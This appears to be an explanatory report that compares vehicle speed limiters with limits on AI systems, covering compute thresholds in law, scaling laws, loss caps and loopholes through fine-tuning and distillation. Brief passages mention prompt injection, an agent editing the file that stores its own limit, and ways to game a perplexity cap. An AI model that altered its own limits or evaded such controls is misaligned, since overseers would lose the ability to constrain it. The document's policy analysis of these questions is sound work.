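# Control parameters that could limit AI systems as a speed limiter limits a vehicle

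## What a speed limiter does, and what an AI equivalent would have to do

A control parameter is a quantity or setting that someone can adjust to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system less able to do harm. Candidates include the amount of computation used to build or run a system, how fast it may act, and which software it may operate. A speed limiter, which road transport has used for decades, keeps a vehicle's measured speed at or below a set value. It is useful because crashes and deaths fall when speed falls. It is less clear whether lowering any measurable quantity in an AI system would reduce harm in the same way, and the vehicle case shows what would be needed to answer that question.

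### How the device works

A speed limiter has a sensor that reads the vehicle's speed, a stored maximum, and a controller that cuts engine power when the speed reaches that maximum. UNECE, the United Nations body that writes many vehicle standards, defines the function as controlling the fuel feed or engine management to hold a vehicle to a fixed maximum speed. Its rules treat adjustable limiters, where the driver chooses the maximum, separately. Volvo Cars' *Speed limiter*, a page from an owner's manual, describes the adjustable kind. Above the chosen speed, the accelerator pedal responds less or the car brakes lightly, and the driver can always override the limiter by pressing the accelerator further down.

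A newer design, intelligent speed assistance, sets its maximum to the local speed limit, which it gets from a camera that reads speed signs or from a digital map. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the version that controls speed to start reducing power within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit, and then to hold a steady speed no more than 5 km/h below it. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder. The override lasts until the speed drops back to the limit or another reset condition applies, such as a new and lower limit. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the vehicle starts.

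The regulation also accepts a system that only warns the driver, so a manufacturer can comply without cutting power. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, estimates in *Intelligent Speed Assistance set for launch on all new EU vehicle types* that systems that intervene could reduce road deaths by 20%, and blames industry pressure for the EU's decision to allow warning-only systems.

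### How closely harm follows speed

The case for limiting speed, and not some other property of a vehicle, rests on a regularity that the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson drew from changes to Sweden's speed limits in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, starts from kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. If the mix of vehicles and road users stays the same and only the speed changes, the energy in the traffic changes with the square of the speed. Nilsson's hypothesis is that the number of injury accidents changes in the same proportion. The chance that an injury accident turns out to be fatal, on the same hypothesis, also changes with the square. Multiplying the two gives a fourth power:

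fatal accidents after = fatal accidents before × (mean speed after ÷ mean speed before)⁴

If mean speed on a road falls by 10%, from 100 to 90 km/h, the model predicts about 34% fewer fatal accidents, because these scale with the fourth power of the speed ratio (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). It predicts 19% fewer injury accidents, which scale with the square (0.9² = 0.81).

The model can be tested against what happened in Sweden in 1979, when the government lowered the limit on some roads from 110 to 90 km/h to save energy. Mean speed fell from 105 to 94 km/h, for which the model predicts a 36% drop in fatal accidents. The actual drop was 52%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 10% to 90%, which is consistent with almost any large drop. Injury accidents are a better test because they are more common. They fell by 25% (interval 11% to 37%), compared with a predicted 20%.

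Estimates of the exponent have since changed. *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013) uses 526 estimates from 115 studies and lists exponents for fatal accidents of 4.1 on rural roads and freeways, 2.6 on urban and residential roads, and 3.5 for all roads together. With those exponents, the same 10% cut in speed prevents about 35%, 24% and 31% of fatal accidents. Elvik also points out that the power model gives the same percentage benefit for slowing from 20 to 15 km/h as for slowing from 100 to 75, although very few accidents at 20 km/h are fatal. An exponential curve avoids this problem because its percentage benefit depends on the number of km/h by which speed falls. With Elvik's coefficient of 0.069 per km/h for fatal accidents, a 10% cut from 100 km/h halves them, while a 10% cut from 50 km/h prevents about 29%. The two curves fit the data on fatal accidents about equally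 well, and the exponential fits slightly better for injury accidents.

*Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) found no sign, in studies with data from after 2000, that better brakes and stability control had weakened this relationship. Its exponents were 5.5 for fatalities and 3.9 for injury accidents, though from only 18 and 31 estimates. (Fatalities should have a higher exponent than fatal accidents, since faster crashes also kill more people per crash.) Two features of the paper matter for the comparison with AI. It included only studies in which an authority had changed a speed limit or its enforcement, so its evidence comes from measuring what happened when people deliberately lowered speeds. It also re-analysed three Australian studies of individual drivers and found a curve of the same shape as for whole roads. The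 case for a limiter depends on this second result, because a limiter acts on one vehicle at a time.

Evidence about limiters came later than the laws that required them. Transport Canada's *Learning from Others* examined Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which had each required truck limiters for more than ten years, and found that no one there had done an empirical study linking the devices to safety. A later American study, *Speed Limiters*, covered about 138,000 trucks in 20 fleets and more than 15,000 crashes. The rate of crashes that a limiter could affect was about half as high for trucks with limiters as for trucks without them. Fleets that choose to fit limiters may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

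Ontario gives a cleaner comparison because the law required the limit there. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation (2019) evaluated a rule that has limited large trucks to 105 km/h since January 2009. According to Truck News' *Truck crashes down 73% in Ontario thanks to speed limiters*, speed-related collisions in which the truck driver was at fault fell 73% after the rule took effect. The figure for other drivers fell 30%, so part of the improvement would probably have happened without the rule.

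### Five tests for a control parameter

Each part of this story corresponds to something an AI limit would also need.

1. **Measurement.** Whoever enforces the limit can read the quantity accurately.
2. **Harm.** Harm rises with the quantity, and falls when someone turns it down.
3. **Enforcement.** The limit takes effect where the system runs.
4. **Avoidance.** Getting around the limit costs more than it is worth to most people.
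5. **Cost.** The system still does most of its useful work under the limit.

Vehicle speed is easy to measure. Every car has a speedometer, and a police officer can check the speed from the roadside without the driver's help. Knowing the right maximum is harder. The European Commission requires intelligent speed assistance to have the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance driven. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. The worst car had the correct limit over 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best car's figures were 98.4% and 90.3%. All three sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain. An AI limit can fail in the same way if the maximum is badly chosen, even when the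 measurement is accurate.

Physics and decades of before-and-after counts both link speed to harm, and few of the candidate parameters for AI have comparable evidence. A speed limiter also enforces its limit well, because the controller sits between the pedal and the engine and works on every journey, whether or not an inspector is watching.

The main weakness of speed limiters is that drivers can avoid them. European law requires intelligent speed assistance to have an override, and drivers can also switch the system off. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 16% of more than 500 truck drivers polled said they turn it off. More than half found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions of their assistance systems distracting or annoying. Fixed truck limiters have no off switch, so some drivers tamper with them.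 Transport Canada gives an estimate of 10–30% for heavy vehicles in Australia. The motive is commercial, because a faster truck has an advantage over its competitors. Inspectors were also scarce, with about 200 officers specialising in heavy vehicles in Sweden.

Speed limiters still improve road safety when this many vehicles escape the limit, because the harm adds up vehicle by vehicle. If a fifth of trucks escape it, the other four fifths are still safer. Partial compliance also helps with AI harms that are small and numerous, such as an office assistant sending messages to the wrong people. It is not enough where a single system could do enormous damage, because one user who ignores the limit could cause that damage.

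The limit has only minor drawbacks. A truck limited to 105 km/h still delivers its load, and Transport Canada cites fuel savings of 3–11% and lower maintenance bills. The main complaint from Britain and Sweden was that trucks with limiters overtook one another very slowly and held up the traffic behind them.

### What there is to limit in an AI system

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that read and write text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a word or part of one. To train a model, a developer uses a computer to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training shapes how it responds. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed across all this training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two numbers, for example, is one FLOP.

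Running the finished model is called inference, and the computation each run uses is called inference compute. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one. Sampling settings control how it picks. The best known is temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

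When a model only produces text, a person has to take any action. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and acts through software tools. It chooses an action, the software carries it out, the result goes back into the model's context, and the model chooses again. Each request to outside software, such as sending an email or running a command, is a tool call. An autonomy level is a grade for how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Researchers measure this danger by the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker gets the intended result.

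Who controls the limits depends on how people access the model. A provider, which serves the model from its own computers, and a deployer, which builds it into a product or business process, can each limit the systems they run. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, run it on their own machine and remove any limits that came with it. Unlike a car, an agent that can run commands may also be able to edit the file that stores its own limit.

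A limit might reduce an AI system's capability or the harm it causes. Capability is what the system can do when it tries, as measured by tests. Harm also depends on what people ask for, what the system can reach and who is watching, so lower test scores are only partial evidence that a limit reduces harm. Nilsson had counts of fatal accidents, but for the rarest and worst AI harms there may be nothing to count.

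### Thresholds, caps and throttles

Debates about AI limits often confuse three arrangements that are distinct in Ontario's truck rule. A threshold is a value above which legal duties begin, but it doesn't forbid anything by itself. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's evaluation defines a large truck as one with a rated weight above 11,793 kg. Owners may operate trucks above that weight, but those trucks need a limiter. A cap is a value that may not be exceeded, here a speed of 105 km/h. A throttle is a mechanism that slows a system as it runs, here the controller that holds back the engine.

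Laws that count training compute mostly set thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose training run exceeds a set number of operations takes on extra duties but may continue training. A deployer who stops an agent after 50 tool calls on one task is using a cap. A provider that queues requests once a customer sends too many in a minute is using a throttle, which delays answers but doesn't block them.

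Thresholds, caps and throttles need different evidence. A threshold only has to pick out roughly the right systems for closer attention, so a loose link between the number and the harm may be good enough. A cap or a throttle has to reduce harm directly, so it needs a link closer to the one in Nilsson's curve. A throttle also works only if the extra time is useful. For example, slowing an agent that deletes files gives a person the chance to step in, if someone is watching.

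### Numbers, grades and sets

Speed is measured on a scale with a true zero and equal steps, so "10% slower" has a definite meaning and an exponent can describe the effect of a change in speed. Training compute, inference compute, actions per minute and context length are also measured on such scales. So is sampling temperature, although harm may not rise steadily as temperature increases.

Autonomy levels are ordered grades. Level 4 gives an agent more freedom than level 2, but not twice as much, and the step from 2 to 3 may matter far more than the step from 3 to 4. An operator can move an agent down a level and measure what changes, but cannot lower its autonomy by 10% or predict the effect of the next step from the effect of the last.

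Tool permissions are an even looser equivalent, because they form a set rather than a single scale. Removing a tool from an agent clearly reduces its permissions. But an agent that can read email and browse the web has neither more nor less permission than one that can run code on an isolated machine. The two agents pose different kinds of risk, and the number of tools is a poor guide to either. An operator who wants to limit such an agent has to decide which tools to remove and sometimes which combinations to forbid.

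## Training compute: how it is counted and how well it predicts capability

Lawmakers have used training compute to set thresholds for regulating AI. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and three American states set theirs at 10²⁶. A developer can use two numbers in the training plan to estimate the compute before the run starts.

### Counting the operations

The two numbers are the model's parameters, which is another name for its weights, and the tokens of text it will train on:

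training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers estimate training compute as 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are used to process the token, as the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some work, mainly the comparisons between tokens in the model's context, but this is a small share of the total unless the texts are very long.

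Two models from 2024 show how the count works. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. It has 671 billion parameters, but it sends each token through only part of the network, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. The rule needs the active number:

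6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

A second way to count training compute uses the number of chips and the hours they ran. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main stage of training. Chips of that type can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed they would have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The 6ND figure is 35% of this maximum, which is normal for a large run because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

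Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is therefore almost four times the EU threshold, and DeepSeek-V3's is a third of it. Llama used more than eleven times as much compute, but the two models had similar abilities. In DeepSeek's own tests, Llama scored 88.6% and DeepSeek-V3 88.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek-V3 was ahead by 59.1% to 51.1%.

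People outside a company often lack the figures for either method. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of notable models, calculates compute from parameters and tokens, or from chips and training time, where developers publish them. For other models it estimates compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are good enough for a rough count of large models, but they can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they assume it does. Unlike police, who can measure a vehicle's speed themselves, a regulator needs the developer's records to get an exact compute count.

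### What each legal number triggers

All the numbers in these laws and bills are thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* compares most of them.

| Law or bill | Line (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk, with duties to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
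| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protections; the strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Incident reports and a state oversight office, with definitions that follow California's | Law, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus audits | Law |
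| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10²⁶, adjustable by rule | Published safety frameworks and incident reports; outside verifiers for the very largest developers | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Safety frameworks, reports before release and audits for developers with revenue above $500 million | Discussion draft |

A developer above the EU compute threshold can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The American laws and bills combine compute with company size. New York's law at first used a different financial test, a minimum of $100 million in compute costs, but the legislature replaced it with California's wording in March 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* makes the three state laws look like a coordinated set, with Illinois adding the audits.

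The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, grew out of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer. The bill counts the compute used for a model's original training and major updates, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. In late August 2026 the bill was still awaiting committee markup, the session at which members debate and amend a text. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one congressman was pressing for a markup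 in September. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted its own federal bill with a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵.

The 10²⁶ figure dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass it. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

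Reports disagree on how many models exceed each line, partly because they mix up different counts. Epoch AI identified 33 models above the lower line, 10²⁵. It compiled the list when Google's Veo 2, a video model from December 2024, was still recent, so today's total is certainly higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the research centre GovAI, predicts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. All these counts are probably too low because developers don't publish every model they train.

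### Scaling laws

The argument for counting operations rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's pretraining loss falls as the model gets bigger and trains on more text. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model reads a huge amount of text and predicts each next token. Developers score each prediction by its loss, which is −log p if the model gave the correct token a probability p. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small. Pretraining loss is the average over text that the model did not train on. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

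Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute increases, with some of the trends holding across more than seven powers of ten. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

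loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is a lower limit on any model's loss, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model gets larger and trains on more text. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between model size and training text, and the best division in this work was about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the formula gives a loss of 1.92 at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.85 at 10²⁵ and 1.80 at 10²⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss above 1.69. The constants come from one set of training data and one kind of model, so the pattern matters more than the exact values.

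Dividing compute poorly between parameters and training tokens wastes some of it. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while its Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion. The 6ND rule gives nearly the same compute for both, 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, but Chinchilla was clearly the better model.

Scaling laws fit their data at least as tightly as Nilsson's power model fits road accidents. But they predict only a model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, while Nilsson's model predicts deaths and injuries. The formula doesn't show what a model can do at a loss of 1.80 that it couldn't do at 1.85. Estimating harm from compute takes three steps, from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to harm, and only the first has a reliable equation.

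### Getting the same capability from less compute

Even that equation holds only while developers train models in the same way. In practice they keep finding better designs, training procedures and data. Researchers call the result algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on models published between 2012 and 2023.

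Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, or a little under two each year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and gains at that size may not carry over to large models.

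A fixed legal threshold on training compute loosens at whatever rate the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose a model needed 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when the executive order appeared. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a developer could match that model in December 2026 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. At Patel and Han's slower rate, it would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still far below the American thresholds.

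Two models from 2026 show a bigger gap than Llama and DeepSeek-V3. The startup Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, after training with about 50 times fewer operations. Magic estimates that its run used around half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so Magic used about 1.6 × 10²³ and DeepSeek about 8 × 10²⁴. Magic then trained a model with ten times more compute, and it beat every public open-weight base model (one that has only been pretrained) in tests of loss. That larger run cost about $4 million and still used less than a fifth of the compute at which the EU presumption applies.

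### Measuring loss instead of compute

Pretraining loss reflects better training methods, which training compute does not, because loss measures how well the trained model predicts data, while compute measures only what went into training it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a common measure for AI companies. The post included OpenAI's own record, which companies rarely publish because it helps competitors.

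OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The overfeed.news article *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing the next token from about 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing from about 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

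*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It plotted loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law alone, each further reduction should require more compute than the last, so a sudden acceleration needs an explanation.

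One possible explanation for the steep line after the breakpoint is that AI has started to speed up AI research. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. The breakpoint coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. The data can't settle which explanation is right, because they cover only thirteen models from one company, and few of those fall after the breakpoint.

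The measurement has problems too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. He also objects that newer models train on more code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code.

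Ivanov's results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* are somewhat reassuring on the last point. He measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of text.

That result matters more for the question of limits. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Developers train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. He used each model's release date and its base model's loss to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Together, the two predicted the scores well (R² = 0.90). Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. So about 52% of the progress happened without any change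 in loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss barely moved between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Capability rose a great deal in that time. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability when companies introduced reasoning models, which use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

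*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch AI's index, as their size suggests, the gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier, where Epoch AI measures a gain of 16.6 points a year.

Training compute is a slightly better measure than loss here, because a legal count can include the operations used for reinforcement learning. It still excludes the extra computation a reasoning model uses each time it answers.

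### A cap on loss

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go further. Such a limit would be a cap, so it needs stronger evidence than a threshold does. If Ivanov's result carried over to the leading companies, which he calls far from certain, holding loss constant would at most halve the speed of progress.

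Another problem with the proposal, as with the scaling formula, is that nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the loss above the floor, as in the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 20 times as much compute if the floor is 0.50, but about 300 times as much if it is 0.65. A company that agreed to stop at 0.70 would therefore not know how large an advance it was giving up.

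A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might struggle to detect subtler ones, such as an unusual tokenizer or a training goal other than predicting the next token.

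Their larger worry is that companies under the cap would keep improving their methods without using them. A thief, or a company that broke the agreement, could then catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal because it would slow development and companies could amend it later. But they would prefer a version that also limited research on pretraining methods.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and also published its loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

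### Whether compute is good enough for a first filter

None of this evidence supports using training compute the way a speed limiter uses speed. The laws use it only as a threshold, and researchers disagree about whether it is suitable even for that.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the use of such thresholds. Compute and capability generally rise together, developers can calculate compute before they train or release a model, and outsiders can check the figure. Large runs also cost so much that a high threshold mostly spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They would use it only as an initial filter, and the developer's obligations would then depend on tests of the model itself.

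Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold to work. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the 6ND rule, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the Llama model took about 7 × 10²³, about a fifth as much. She recommends thresholds that are updated as the field changes, and a risk index that combines compute with other measures.

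Much of the disagreement is about which models a filter has to catch. The companies with the most compute can use better algorithms too, so the most capable model at any moment will probably have had a very large training run. A threshold of 10²⁶ should catch it, which is what Heim and Koessler need if new dangers appear first in the most capable models. But a capability that is dangerous when two companies have it is still dangerous when fifty do, and by then many of their models may fall below the threshold. Hooker is right about the companies that catch up later, and the Magic result makes her case stronger than it was in 2024.

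The investor David Sacks, whom President Trump chose as his AI adviser, makes the opposite complaint, that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations catches small firms. Magic spent about $0.5 million on 1.6 × 10²³ operations and about $4 million on ten times as many. At those rates, 10²⁵ operations would cost between $25 million and $32 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments, which a well-funded startup can afford. California's revenue test would exempt such a company from the strictest duties even if it trained a model above 10²⁶. The EU presumption has no revenue test, so Sacks's objection is stronger there, although a startup whose model trails the leaders can try to rebut the presumption.

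The European Commission can already amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California's law requires a yearly reassessment. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would fit the purpose of the laws better than a count of operations, but a developer can only test a capability once the model has it, while a compute count is available before training begins.

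The AI Act also has a version of the moving standard, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. That keeps the regulated group small, but a model can drop out of the group when better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before.

Lowering the compute line over time would keep such models covered, but it would also cover many more models. EU negotiators agreed on a line of 10²⁵ in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has halved every eight months since then, the equivalent line in December 2026 is about 4 × 10²³, and at Magic's prices a company could cross it for less than $1.5 million.

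## How developers and chip makers adapt to compute limits

Lowering a threshold can compensate for better training methods, but it doesn't help if some of the operations aren't counted. Developers often build on an existing model, and the count for the new model may not include the operations used to train the old one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes three ways this happens: fine-tuning a model, reusing it to train another, and enlarging it. The paper also covers extra inference compute, which can substitute for training. When it was written, President Biden's executive order still set the American threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have since settled several of the paper's questions for the EU. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission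 will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, selected dataset, for example to make it better at mathematics. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. If a law counts only the original run, a developer can stop that run just short of the threshold and call the rest of the training fine-tuning.

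The EU count closes this gap for the company that built the model. The Commission treats everything the company does after the start of the large pretraining run as work on the same model and adds up all the compute. California's SB 53 also counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A gap remains when a different company does the fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, that company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify Llama and stay under this limit, although training a new model with that much compute would exceed the EU threshold. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that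 poses systemic risk.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a limit of 15% for the American threshold, with successive rounds of fine-tuning added together. They estimated that loss varies by about 1% by chance, so a 2% fall would be a real improvement, and calculated that this would take 14.4% more compute. However, the exponent they used describes only the part of the loss above its floor. With the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, cutting a model's total loss by 2% from its level at 10²⁴ FLOP takes about three and a half times as much compute, and an extra 15% would barely change total loss.

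Average loss is also a poor test of fine-tuning, which mostly improves narrow skills. Google fine-tuned its mathematics model Minerva with less than 10% of the original training compute, and the model's scores on mathematics tests rose substantially. Both the 15% limit and the one-third limit would miss a gain like that.

The simplest remedy would be to add every modifier's compute to the original total, but anyone who adjusted Llama 3.1 405B, however slightly, would then have a model above the EU threshold. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos reject the remedy for this reason, and the Commission's limit of a third exempts nearly everyone who modifies these models.

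### Distillation and other reuse

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student acquires part of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. The EU's count of training compute includes the student's training and, unless the training text is public, the operations the teacher used to write it. If the teacher writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The count excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

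Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write 10 trillion tokens and trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the sums are:

- writing the text: 2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ ≈ 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- training the student: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- training the teacher (not counted): 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The official count is 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to about 4.8 × 10²⁵. If someone had already published the 10 trillion tokens, the official count would be 1.8 × 10²⁴.

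The compute count is also hard to check when the teacher model belongs to someone else. Some companies collect the outputs of a rival's model, sometimes through large numbers of accounts opened for the purpose. They usually don't know how many parameters that model has, so they can't work out how much compute it used to produce those outputs.

A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos would extend the legal duties to any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, whether or not the teacher was released. The guidelines may already do this when one company makes both models, because they treat a company's later development as part of the same model and give distillation as an example. They don't do this for a student made by another company.

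Their alternative is to lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10²⁴ in the EU. The evidence for a factor of ten is mixed. Some of it concerns size, such as TinyBERT being 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller student isn't necessarily as capable. In the one direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute for the same performance, a factor of 2.5. The savings are larger in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a program that learned from expert teachers needed about a tenth of the training steps to match one that started from scratch, and finally beat it by 42%.

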